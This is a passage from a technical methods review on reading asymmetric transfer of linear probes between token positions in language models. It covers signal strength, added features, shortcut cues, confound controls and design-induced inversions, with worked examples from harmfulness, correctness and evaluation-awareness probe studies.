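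Neuroscientists have reasoned in the same way. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier trained on brain responses to digits could also tell numbers apart when volunteers saw dots, but a classifier trained on dots failed on digits. The experimenters took this as support for the theory that only some of the neurons that respond to numbers of dots also respond to digits.

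This reasoning fails when the asymmetry is reversed. If the response probe worked on the prompt and the prompt probe failed in the response, the same reasoning would imply that the model had copied the response's code back into the prompt, which a decoder-only transformer cannot do. An asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show which way information moved, or whether it moved at all.

### Unequal signal strength

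Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck built pairs of artificial datasets that contained the same neural code and still got asymmetric transfer. They simulated brain scans on a grid of 900 voxels, the small volumes of tissue that a scanner measures separately. Two conditions activated 392 of these voxels. Half of the 392 responded twice as strongly to the first condition as to the second, and the other half did the opposite. Each dataset had 16 trials per condition, and the two datasets differed only in how much random noise they contained. The researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, then swapped the two. They averaged the results over 20 random pairs at each combination of noise levels.

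When the two datasets were equally noisy, transfer accuracy was about the same in both directions. When one was much noisier, transfer was better from the noisier dataset to the cleaner one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other.

A classifier can do better when trained on noisy data and tested on clean data than the other way around. Although it learns more from clean data, noise hurts testing more than training. Training averages the noise over many examples, but the classifier has to score each test example with all of its noise.

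A short calculation makes this precise for a difference-of-means probe. Suppose positions A and B share one direction, the noise is equal in D directions, and the probe has n training examples per class. The probe's direction is the true difference between the classes plus an error, and in units of the noise variance the squared length of that error is about 2D/n. The cosine between the fitted direction and the true one is therefore about

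$$\frac{d'_A}{\sqrt{(d'_A)^2 + 2D/n}}$$

for a probe trained at A. Multiplying this cosine by the signal at the test position gives the two transfer scores:

$$d'_{A \to B} \approx \frac{d'_A\, d'_B}{\sqrt{(d'_A)^2 + 2D/n}} \qquad\quad d'_{B \to A} \approx \frac{d'_A\, d'_B}{\sqrt{(d'_B)^2 + 2D/n}}$$

The numerators are identical, and each denominator contains the signal at the training position, so transfer from the weaker position to the stronger one is always better than the reverse. With unlimited training data, the two scores approach d'_B and d'_A, so the asymmetry equals the difference in signal. With very little data, 2D/n dominates both denominators, and both the asymmetry and most of the transfer disappear.

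The formula comes close to the simulated result. Across all 392 responsive voxels, signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.4 give d' values of about 1.5 and 12. With D = 900 and n = 16, a difference-of-means probe should then be about 80% accurate when trained on the noisy dataset and tested on the clean one, and 72% accurate in the other direction. If the ratio in the cleaner dataset is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the predicted accuracies are 86% and 73%.

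Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck instead attribute the effect to how a support vector machine places its boundary. When the training data are clean, the boundary depends on a few nearby examples, and a small tilt in it causes more errors if the test data are noisy. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found the asymmetry with linear discriminant analysis, which doesn't depend on a few boundary examples.

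The scores at the start of this section can arise in the same way. Let the signal be weak on the prompt (d' = 1) and strong in the response (d' = 3), with a single direction shared by both. The fitted prompt probe has a cosine of 0.80 with that direction and the fitted response probe 0.98. These are realistic values: with 500 examples per class and noise spread over 140 directions, the formula gives 0.80 and 0.97. The four scores are:

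| Probe fitted on | d' on the prompt | d' in the response | AUROC on the prompt | AUROC in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 3 × 0.80 = 2.40 | 0.714 | 0.955 |
| Response | 1 × 0.98 = 0.98 | 3 × 0.98 = 2.94 | 0.756 | 0.981 |

In this example, the model represents harmfulness along the same direction at both positions. The representation is clearer in the response, but nothing new has been added to it.

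### An added feature

Now suppose the model does add information in the response. Both positions share a feature with a d' of 2, such as the harmfulness of the request. The response also carries an independent feature with a d' of 4, such as the refusal the model is writing. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and there is enough training data for both probes to be ideal.

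On the prompt, the two classes differ by 2 along the shared direction and do not differ along the added one, so the ideal prompt probe uses only the shared direction. In the response, they differ by 2 along the shared direction and 4 along the added one. The ideal response probe therefore weights the added direction twice as heavily as the shared one, and its native d' is √(2² + 4²) = 4.47.

The prompt probe has a d' of 2 at both positions, because it ignores the added feature. The response probe puts most of its weight on a direction that is pure noise on the prompt. Only 2/4.47 of its unit weight vector lies along the shared direction, so its d' there is 2 × 0.447 = 0.89. The resulting AUROC values look much like those for unequal signal:

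| Probe and test position | Unequal signal, same code | Added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt probe on the prompt (native) | 0.714 | 0.921 |
| Prompt probe in the response | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Response probe on the prompt | 0.756 | 0.736 |
| Response probe in the response (native) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

In both cases, transfer from prompt to response scores nearly 0.2 higher than the reverse, so readers of a paper that reported only the two transfer scores could not tell whether the code was unchanged or extended.

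Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck simulated a version of this case, in which the informative voxels of one dataset were a subset of those in the other. Classifiers trained on the dataset with fewer informative voxels did better on the other dataset than classifiers trained and tested in the opposite direction. When the subset was only 20% of the larger set of informative voxels, this happened even with equal noise in both datasets. They conclude that an asymmetry can indicate a subset only if the noise levels are similar.

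Even when two datasets have equal noise, the one with fewer informative voxels contains less signal. With 20% of the voxels and the same noise, its d' is 45% of the larger set's (√0.2 = 0.447). Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck acknowledge that the ratios they give for the smaller set describe its noise level rather than its true signal-to-noise ratio.

They also varied how much two equal-sized sets overlapped. With partial overlap, an asymmetry appeared at smaller differences in noise than with full overlap, but it was weaker.

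In the added-feature example, the prompt probe keeps 45% of the native d' in the response (2/4.47), and the response probe keeps 45% of the native d' on the prompt (0.89/2). Under the cosine model from the previous section, these fractions are equal for any pair of ideal probes. The raw transfer scores differ only because the native scores do, so the fraction a probe keeps is evidence about the code, and the asymmetry adds no further evidence.

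### Comparing the transferred probe with the native one

The two worked examples can be told apart by the native score on the prompt, which is the score of the probe trained there. With unequal signal and the same code, the response probe scores 0.756 on the prompt, slightly better than the prompt probe's 0.714. With an added feature, the response probe scores 0.736, far below the prompt probe's 0.921.

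If the same direction carries the signal at both positions, the response probe has learned it where the signal is stronger, so its estimate of that direction should be at least as accurate as the prompt probe's. When tested on the prompt, the response probe should therefore score at least as well as the prompt probe. If it scores clearly lower, it also gives weight to something that doesn't help on the prompt.

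The comparison is useful only from the stronger position to the weaker one. In the response, the prompt probe scores below the native probe in both examples (0.955 against 0.981, and 0.921 against 0.999). More training data would help distinguish these shortfalls. With unlimited data, the prompt probe would match the native probe at 0.983 in the unequal-signal example but stay at 0.921 in the added-feature example.

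A shortfall doesn't show that the model added a feature, because a rotation has the same effect. A single feature that rotated by 63 degrees while its d' grew from 2 to 4.47 would give the same four scores as the added-feature example. Crossed cases, such as harmful requests that the model accepts, can distinguish the two. If refusal is a separate feature, these requests should lack it but keep the shared one, whereas a single rotated feature has no separate part that could be missing.

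Matching the native score isn't conclusive either, because a badly trained native probe is easy to match. Suppose the shared feature has a d' of 1 on the prompt and 2 in the response, and the response adds a feature with a d' of 4. Suppose also that the prompt probe has so little training data that its cosine with the shared direction is only 0.4. Its native score is then 0.61. The response probe scores 0.62 on the prompt, so it passes despite the large added feature. Refitting the native probe on half of the prompts is a good safeguard. If the score drops noticeably, the score from the full set has not yet reached its ceiling.

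Sampling error can also explain a small asymmetry. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.034, so 0.756 and 0.714 could easily come out in the opposite order on a new sample of prompts. The gap between 0.921 and 0.736 is much too large to be sampling error. Both probes also need the same number of training examples and the same kind of normalization, or the response probe may have an advantage or a handicap unrelated to the code.

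In the running example's invented matrix, instruction-to-template transfer scores 0.90 and the reverse scores 0.74. Unequal signal can't explain this gap, because the native scores, 0.95 and 0.97, are almost the same. The instruction probe keeps 68% of the native d' and the template probe only 39%. If the noise were equal in all directions, both would keep 68%, and the template probe would score about 0.87.

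Differences in noise between the two positions could explain the rest of the asymmetry. A direction that carries refusal at the template token may vary at the instruction for unrelated reasons, such as the topic of the request. The template probe would pick up this variation as noise when tested at the instruction, but the instruction probe would be unaffected because it ignores that direction. In the added-feature example, doubling the prompt's noise along the added direction lowers the response probe's score on the prompt from 0.736 to 0.634 and leaves the other three scores unchanged.

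### Shortcuts in the training data

A probe can also transfer badly because its training data let it rely on a cue that is absent elsewhere. For example, a response probe that relies on the word "Sorry" will fail on the prompt even if harmfulness has the same direction at both positions. Two studies of language models provide evidence of this kind of asymmetry, though both compare probes from different datasets rather than different token positions.

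In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether models recognize emotions or only emotional words. He used 80 texts that name the emotion, with phrases like "I was devastated", and 96 that convey it only through the situation. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the 96 himself. One describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn across from it. He trained linear probes to distinguish eight emotions, using activations from six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

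In all six models, probes trained on the texts without emotional words did better on the texts with them than the reverse. These are the AUROC values for the three instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Trained with keywords, tested without | Native score without keywords | Trained without keywords, tested with | Native score with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.809 | 0.933 | 0.924 | 0.999 |
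| Llama 3 8B | 0.925 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.956 | 1.000 |

Keeman thinks the asymmetry arises because the keyword-trained probes rely partly on words that are missing from the other texts, while the keyword-free probes have to learn a more general signal. The asymmetry was about 11 points in the two smallest models and between 1.5 and 3.5 points in the others. He takes this as a sign that larger models represent an emotion more similarly across texts that convey it in different ways.

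Unequal signal can't fully explain the asymmetry. It would produce an asymmetry in the same direction, because the keyword-free texts have the weaker native scores. But if it were the only cause, the keyword-trained probes would match the native scores on those texts, and they fall short in every model, by 0.124 in the smallest instruction-tuned one.

The results also fit an added feature, where keyword-rich texts carry the general emotion signal plus a lexical one. A probe trained on keyword-free texts should then do about as well on keyword-rich texts as on keyword-free ones, like the prompt probe that scored 0.921 at both positions. In the two smallest models, the scores are close (0.924 on keyword-rich texts against 0.933 on keyword-free ones, and 0.961 against 0.954). In the four larger models, the probe scores 0.03 to 0.04 lower on the keyword-rich texts, so the two codes differ in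 some other way as well.

That difference may not involve emotional words. One set of texts came from a crowdsourced collection and the other from a single author who controlled the topics, so they also differ in style and content. In four of the six models, the activations clustered more by set than by emotion. The probes were also trained on only 10 or 12 texts per emotion. A cleaner test would add emotional words to the same situations and change nothing else.

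The second study, *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict the remaining length of a reply. Some of its datasets contained ordinary questions and problems, and two synthetic ones contained prompts asking the model to count up or down. Across three models, probes trained on ordinary data beat a constant guess on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 combinations, while probes trained on counting beat it on ordinary data in none of 22.

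In counting tasks, a single number in the prompt determines the length of the reply. The paper suggests that a probe trained on counting can use any direction correlated with that number, even if the direction is unrelated to length in other texts. Ordinary questions have many different structures, so a probe trained on them has to use a direction that works for all of them, and that direction also works for counting.

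The two counting tasks show how specific such a cue can be. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on counting down had a native error 4% as large as that of a constant guess, but on counting up its error was 56% larger than a constant guess's. When the model counts down, the number it has just written nearly determines how much is left. When it counts up, that number rises as the remaining length falls, so a probe that had learned to use it would predict a longer remaining length as the end got closer. This explanation fits the result well, but the paper doesn't test it.

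Unequal signal could contribute here too. In Llama, the native errors were 4% and 30% of a constant guess's error on the counting tasks, and 55% to 73% on ordinary data, so transfer was again better from the weaker signal to the stronger. The amount of training data is a less likely cause. The counting sets had only 301 examples each, while some of the others had thousands, but one of the best sources was a set of 800 reasoning problems, and the researchers had to drop more than a third of those because the replies were too long.

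The scoring may exaggerate the failures. The study measures the average error in tokens, so a probe that tracks the remaining length perfectly but always predicts 200 tokens too few would count as a failure. Yes/no probes have the same problem when their threshold shifts. A constant offset doesn't affect the correlation between predicted and true length, so that correlation would show whether the counting probes had learned anything general.

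*Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015), a review of such experiments in brain research, describes a related problem that doesn't require an artificial dataset. A classifier gives most weight to the features that best separate the classes in its training data, which may not be the features that both conditions share. A penalty on large weights can make the classifier neglect the shared features altogether. In the running example, a response probe could ignore a usable harmfulness direction because refusal separates the same replies better.

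### The least predictable persona gives the best probe

Gilg and colleagues found large asymmetries in their matrix for seven personas of Gemma-3-27B. For half of the 21 pairs of personas, the correlation between predicted and measured preferences differed by at least 0.19 between the two directions of transfer. The largest difference was 0.45, between the evil persona and the mathematician. How similar two personas' preferences are can't explain the asymmetry, because the correlation between their preferences is the same in both directions.

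The probe trained on the contrarian, a persona that prefers whatever task nobody else would choose, transferred best at all five layers tested. Yet it predicted the contrarian's own preferences less accurately than any other persona's probe predicted that persona's preferences. The probe trained on the slacker, a persona that prefers the task with the least effort, was the most accurate on its own persona but transferred worst.

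The asymmetry may come from unequal signal. The contrarian's choices may be less consistent, which would add noise to its measured preferences. A probe could average out much of that noise over 4,000 training tasks, but no probe could predict the noisy preferences well at test time. The contrarian would then do better as a source than as a target in almost every pair, which is roughly what the matrix shows. This explanation is inferred from the pattern, and Gilg and colleagues did not test it.

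But unequal signal can't easily explain why the contrarian's probe was the best source overall. For a fixed target persona, the formula predicts that the probe with the strongest training signal will transfer best, and the contrarian's signal should be among the weakest. A persona's average as a source excludes its own preferences as a target, so the contrarian's average leaves out preferences that are probably hard to predict. This accounts for a small part of its probe's lead, but the rest needs another explanation.

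A shortcut could explain the asymmetry. The slacker's preferences depend largely on how long and difficult a task is, which a probe can probably detect without representing preference. The slacker's probe would then be accurate on the slacker but useless for a mathematician who enjoys hard problems. The contrarian's tastes have no such obvious marker, so its probe may have had to use a more general direction. One could test this by removing length and difficulty from the activations and checking whether the slacker's probe still performs as well on the slacker.

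More varied training data improved transfer. With the total fixed at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation on personas outside the training set rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. This slightly favours the shortcut reading, because a cue that works for only one persona is less useful to a probe that has to fit several. However, the result isn't specific to the slacker or the contrarian.

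The weights of these probes are surprisingly dissimilar given how well they transfer. Between personas, the average cosine was 0.09 and the highest 0.31, while the average correlation in transfer was about 0.44. As with the researchers' probes from different layers, the weights can differ along directions in which the activations barely vary. For two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, the correlation between their scores on the same activations is

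$$r = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The cosine between the weights is the special case in which the activations vary equally in all directions.

A low cosine between the prompt probe and the response probe is weak evidence of different codes, because probes with a low cosine can still produce similar scores. Suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along two others. Probes with weights (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95) have a cosine of 0.09, but their scores correlate at 0.91 because the direction they share contributes most of the variation in both. Correlating the two probes' scores on the same test activations is a better test.

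### Reporting both directions

According to Kaplan and colleagues, some brain research papers average the two directions, some report only one, and some report both separately. They recommend reporting both, so that researchers can't pick the better result after seeing the scores. In the two worked examples, averaging gives 0.856 and 0.829, which hides both the asymmetry and the difference between an unchanged code and an extended one.

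When Kaplan and colleagues wrote their review, it was an open question whether the training data should come from the noisier condition or the cleaner one. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck argue that training on the noisier one gives better transfer. They cite seven published brain studies in support, but they note that two of these averaged the two directions of transfer and two reported only one direction. Kaplan and colleagues describe a study of Portuguese speakers who had learned English late, in which classifiers did slightly better when trained on Portuguese words and tested on English ones than the reverse. If the native language produces the stronger signal, as they suppose, this result is the opposite of what Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck would predict.

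Both papers recommend publishing both scores, but van den Hurk and Op de Beeck would base the conclusion on the better one. This makes sense if the question is whether the two conditions share anything at all, because noise at the weaker position can reduce accuracy to chance in one direction even when the similarity is real. Success in the other direction is still evidence of overlap. In one experiment in the review, a classifier trained on imagined hand actions recognized performed ones in a region of the parietal lobe, but one trained on performed actions failed to recognize imagined ones. The first result is enough to show that imagined and performed actions have something in common there.

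The better score doesn't measure how much they have in common, though. In the added-feature example, the prompt probe's 0.921 in the response would look like nearly complete agreement, although the probe keeps less than half of the native d'. Kaplan and colleagues suggest comparing transfer with the best score within either condition, which they call a "soft ceiling". For token positions, the native score at the test position is a more informative comparison. In the unequal-signal example, the best native score is 0.981, so the response probe's 0.756 on the prompt would look like a large loss, even though it is higher than the prompt's native score of 0.714.

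## Confounds that imitate or hide a shared representation

The native score at the test position shows how well a moved probe could have scored there, but not what the probe detects. A harmfulness probe may score 0.90 at two positions only because it detects alarming words at both, which can look like a shared representation of harmfulness. It may also score 0.58 in the response because the reply is longer than the prompt and formatted differently, even if the two positions share a representation. Extra controls can expose both errors, but each catches only some of the causes.

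### Words that go with the label

Harmful requests contain words such as "steal" and "weapon" more often than harmless ones do. Attention can carry information about which words appeared to later tokens, and replies often repeat the words. A refusal of the lock question might begin, "I can't help you pick a lock". A probe that detects "pick" could then succeed at the question mark, at the last template token and in the response. The transfer matrix would have high scores in every cell, as it would if the model computed harmfulness once and carried the result forward. One warning sign is a high score in the first layers, where little of the request's meaning has been computed.

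The usual control is a classifier that receives only the text. It has to use the same data split as the probe. A common version fits a logistic regression to each text's word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most texts (TF-IDF). Laubrock compared his authorship probes with four baselines under the same cross-validation. The baselines used, respectively, short character sequences, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the text's average input embedding before the first layer.

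When testing transfer between positions, the researcher should also train a text classifier on the instructions and test it on the replies. If the classifier does as well as the probe, shared words are enough to explain the transfer. The average-embedding baseline suits this test best because it is also a linear probe.

The text of a response can reveal much of what a probe is trained to detect. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier to tell sycophantic replies from others. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinion questions for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.88 and 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. Activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama.

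*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares probes with text classifiers on two sets of prompts, although it moves probes between models and not between token positions. It trained harmfulness probes on XSTest, whose safe prompts also sound alarming ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The paper then tested the probes and text classifiers on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful, and the text classifier's AUROC fell to 0.640.

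| Base model | Probe on XSTest | Margin over text | Probe on OR-Bench | Margin over text | Benign but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest but by only 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions, so they respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds. Using only ordinary instructions as the harmless class would have hidden this, because every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998 on that easier test.

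When moved to the distilled models, the probes kept almost the same AUROC on XSTest but flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound alarming. A probe can therefore keep nearly all of its AUROC and still raise many false alarms, because a sensitivity to alarming wording can transfer too. The same could happen when a probe is moved between two token positions in one model.

Researchers can also remove some of the overlap in advance. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) trained a probe on isolated words and tested it on words in running text, after splitting the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both sets. In Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.94 on isolated test words and 0.91 in running text. In the lock example, researchers would keep "pick" out of the training requests if the test requests contain it. Holding out the test words prevents the probe from memorizing them, but the training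 set can still contain related words with similar embeddings.

### A variable that travels with the label

A probe that beats a text classifier may still be detecting a different variable from the one it was trained to predict. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict when a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a TF-IDF classifier by 0.11, but it beat a predictor fitted to entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, by only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). Much of the probe's score may therefore come from detecting the model's uncertainty.

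A variable that correlates with the labeled property and keeps the same direction across positions produces high native and transfer scores, just as the property itself would. For example, a probe trained to detect harmfulness can detect refusal instead, so the test set needs harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used such cases to study probes for correct answers. A model usually considers its correct answers correct, so a probe may detect the model's own judgement instead of the truth. Crossing the two variables gives four kinds of answer:

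| | Model judges its answer correct | Model judges its answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | A | B |
| **Answer is wrong** | C | D |

Four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each of a set of mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer and picked one of each at random. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct, and discarded uncertain judgements, where the probability of "Yes" was between 0.3 and 0.7. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model received the question about its correctness.

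A probe for correctness should rank correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse. Suppose that endorsed and rejected answers differ by 2 noise standard deviations along one direction, and that correct and wrong answers differ by 1 along a perpendicular direction. A probe trained only on correct endorsed answers and wrong rejected answers weights the two directions 2 to 1. It separates those two groups with a d' of √5, or 2.24, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. On correct rejected answers and wrong endorsed answers, the two differences have opposite signs, so the probe's d' for correctness is (1 − 4)/√5 = −1.34 and its AUROC is 0.17.

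The measured directions behaved similarly. Lu subtracted the mean activation of wrong answers from that of correct ones, ignoring self-judgement, then tested the direction from mathematics on films and the direction from films on mathematics. In all eight combinations of model and source domain, the direction ranked C above B, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874. On these conflict cases, the scores therefore followed the model's opinion, even though the direction was built from correctness labels.

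Lu then estimated a separate direction for each variable from the four mean activations:

$$w_{\text{judgement}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big]$$

$$w_{\text{correctness}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big]$$

Each formula compares two values of one variable while holding the other fixed. After transfer to the other subject, the judgement direction predicted self-judgement on conflict cases with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, below chance in every combination. Neither answer length nor the answers' probability under the model explained the difference, and directions from shuffled labels did not reproduce it.

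A direction with no information about correctness should score 0.5, so these low values need an explanation. One possibility is that answers with the same yes/no label differ in confidence. Suppose the activations vary only with confidence, which averages 0.95 for A, 0.80 for C, −0.80 for B and −0.95 for D. The second formula then gives (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15, a small step towards higher confidence. That "correctness" direction would rank C far above B, although nothing in the activations represents correctness. Matching the answers on exact confidence, not just on "yes" or "no", would test this.

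Lu moved directions between subjects, not between token positions, and because the questions were selected, they don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. The lesson for a transfer matrix is to score conflict cases separately in every cell. If a harmfulness probe trained on instruction tokens still measures harmfulness rather than refusal on response tokens, it should still rank accepted harmful requests above refused harmless ones.

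### Inversions that the test design produces

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, probes scored below chance at the last token of the sentence, between 0.28 and 0.32, only when the researchers held out one of the three word pairs for testing. When training and test sentences used the same pairs, a probe identified whether a person performs or undergoes an action with an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989. Even random low-dimensional projections of the activations scored between 0.313 and 0.330 in Gemma 3 12B. The paper doesn't propose a mechanism for the below-chance scores.

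Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, show how a careful design can produce an inversion. In their example, a brain scanner records conditions A and B once in each of four runs. The conditions have no effect at all. The signal is 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second, so the experimenter balances the order:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
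| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Conditions A and B both average 15 across the four runs, and a t-test finds no difference. But a classifier that trains on three runs and predicts the fourth has 0% accuracy. With run 1 held out, the training averages are 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In run 1, however, A is 10 and B is 20. The same happens with every other run. Because the two conditions have equal averages over the full dataset, the condition that is higher in the held-out run is always lower on average in the other three.

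Something similar can happen with three word pairs. Suppose the activations contain a cue that goes with the active role in two pairs and with the passive role in the third. If the researcher holds out the third pair, the probe learns the wrong sign and scores 0%. If the researcher holds out either of the other pairs, the two training pairs cancel and the probe scores 50%. The average is 33%. If the cue went with the same role in all three pairs, the average would be 100%. When the signs are random, the average is 33% with probability three quarters and 100% with probability one quarter, so the expected accuracy is still 50%, although no single set of three pairs would produce it.

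The reported 0.28 to 0.32 is close to a third, which fits this account but doesn't confirm it. The cue would also have to be specific to the last token, because the same test at the entity token gave 0.594 to 0.644 for the full activations.

In real prompts, the sign of a cue's correlation with the label can change from one group to another. On XSTest, prompt length in characters had an average AUROC of 0.508 for harmfulness, but it ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across the eight groups of prompts. A probe that had learned to treat longer prompts as more harmful would score well above chance on one group and well below chance on another.

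The diagonal of the transfer matrix helps identify such cases. If the model reverses a code between two positions, each probe still works at its own position. An inversion caused by the test design can also appear on the diagonal, as it did in the role study, which trained and tested at the same position. Researchers should therefore hold out the same groups in the diagonal cells as in the transfer cells. A reversal during a conversation needs a different explanation if the same probe still ranks generic questions correctly.

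Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design variables themselves. In their example, the researcher replaces each brain measurement with the condition, the run number or the trial number. The classifier scores 100% when given the condition and 50% when given the run number, as it should, but 0% when given the trial number, which reveals the problem. For a probe, the researcher can replace the activation with prompt length, sentence type or word-pair number.

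In the brain example, holding out two runs with opposite orders fixes the problem and gives exactly 50%. Choosing the order at random in each run gives 50% only on average, since any one experiment would score 0%, 75% or 100%, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Probes need folds that balance the suspected cue in both the training and the test set, or enough groups to keep random imbalances small.

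### Length, format and topic

A response token differs from the end of the instruction in more than position. It is further from the request, has more text before it, and belongs to a reply with its own format and topic. If a probe trained at the end of the instruction fails on a response token, any of these differences could be responsible. The matrix would show high native scores and low transfer scores, just as it would if the model had re-encoded the information.

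In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, deleting the sentence numbers also shortened the text, which makes the failed transfer hard to interpret. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) trained readouts of a model's commitment to an answer before the model states one, and found that a format change can be enough to disrupt transfer. Readouts trained on several prompt formats together succeeded, but on a format they had not been trained on, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. Adjusting the mean and scale of the activations did not restore the correlation and sometimes made it negative.

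The paper concludes that the information is present in every format but has different coordinates in each. Training on both positions together is a useful way to check that the information is present, but it can't show that the positions share a direction. If the information lies along perpendicular directions at the two positions, with a native d' of 3 at each, a probe halfway between those directions has a d' of 2.1 and an AUROC of 0.93 at both positions, even though a probe trained at only one would have an AUROC of 0.5 at the other.

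To separate two factors, a researcher needs examples of every combination of them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Earlier comparisons used rigidly formatted benchmark questions and casual user requests, so a probe could succeed by detecting the format alone. The paper adds test-like prompts in a casual format and user requests in a benchmark format.

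*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) controls for the same factors by matching prompts instead. It builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style, length and topic, but one mentions a test and the other presents a real request. Matching removes length and topic as explanations, but the probe could still depend on the words that mention the test.

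For positions, the factors to cross are distance and phase. The researcher can place the same neutral sentence after the lock question, once at the end of the user's turn and once at the start of a supplied reply, and read the probe at its last word. Extra neutral text before the sentence sets the distance, counting the template tokens. The scores in this table are invented:

| Distance from the question mark | Sentence in the user's turn | Sentence in the reply |
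|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 60 tokens | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Distance causes almost all of the loss here. A researcher who compared only the nearby token in the user's turn with the distant token in the reply would have seen a drop from 0.90 to 0.70 and might have attributed it to the change of speaker.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* inserts the same line-break token immediately after a list of sentences and again 16, 64 and 256 tokens later, with neutral text in between. This varies the distance from the list while keeping the probed token the same. The paper trains a new probe at each distance, which measures how far past the list the information remains readable. Applying the nearest probe unchanged at the other three positions would test whether the same direction still carries the information.

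Sometimes the researcher can't fix the length, for example when the model writes its own replies. Lu compared conflict cases of matched length, and also regressed the probe scores on length and answer probability and subtracted the predicted scores. Matching discards data and a linear regression can miss a curved relationship, so it is reassuring when the two methods agree.

### Positions before the information has appeared

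One way to test the whole procedure is to apply it at a position where it has to fail. The requests "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" and "How do I fix my neighbour's lock?" are identical through the word "I", at position 6, so the model has the same activations for both at positions 4 to 6, and no probe can separate them there. If one of these positions is added to the transfer matrix, all the scores in its row and column should be near 0.5.

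*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala et al., 2026) includes such a control in a study of Greek word order. Greek marks the subject and object with word endings, so "the teacher that the student likes is leaving" can also have the order "the teacher that likes the student is leaving" without a change of meaning. The researchers trained probes to distinguish the two orders in three Greek-tuned models. The probes scored above chance from the early layers onwards on the tokens after "that", but were at chance in every layer on the tokens up to and including "that".

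This near-chance result is more a check on the procedure than evidence about the model, because the two sentences in a pair are identical up to and including "that". A high score would have pointed to a faulty split or an indexing error. A score clearly below chance would also have been suspicious, because it can occur when a pair is split between the training and test sets. The two sentences have identical early activations but opposite labels, so a probe that memorizes the training example will get the test example wrong.

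Passing the control doesn't validate every later result. Zacharopoulos and colleagues also trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers, rather than at different token positions. The AUROC was below chance. They interpret this as late layers recoding both word orders towards the standard one. The probe classified 99.3% of the non-standard sentences as standard, but also 98.0% of the standard ones. Those percentages look like the result of a shifted threshold, so only the AUROC is evidence that the ranking reversed. Even that need not mean that a direction in the residual stream reversed, because the probe's inputs were four summary statistics of the activations (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis).

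With ordinary prompts, a probe's score at early positions can reveal a surface cue. If harmful requests in a dataset tend to begin with "Write a" and harmless ones with "How do I", the probe will score above 0.5 before any harmful content has appeared. Comparing that score with the score at the end of the instruction shows how much the opening words could contribute to the later score.

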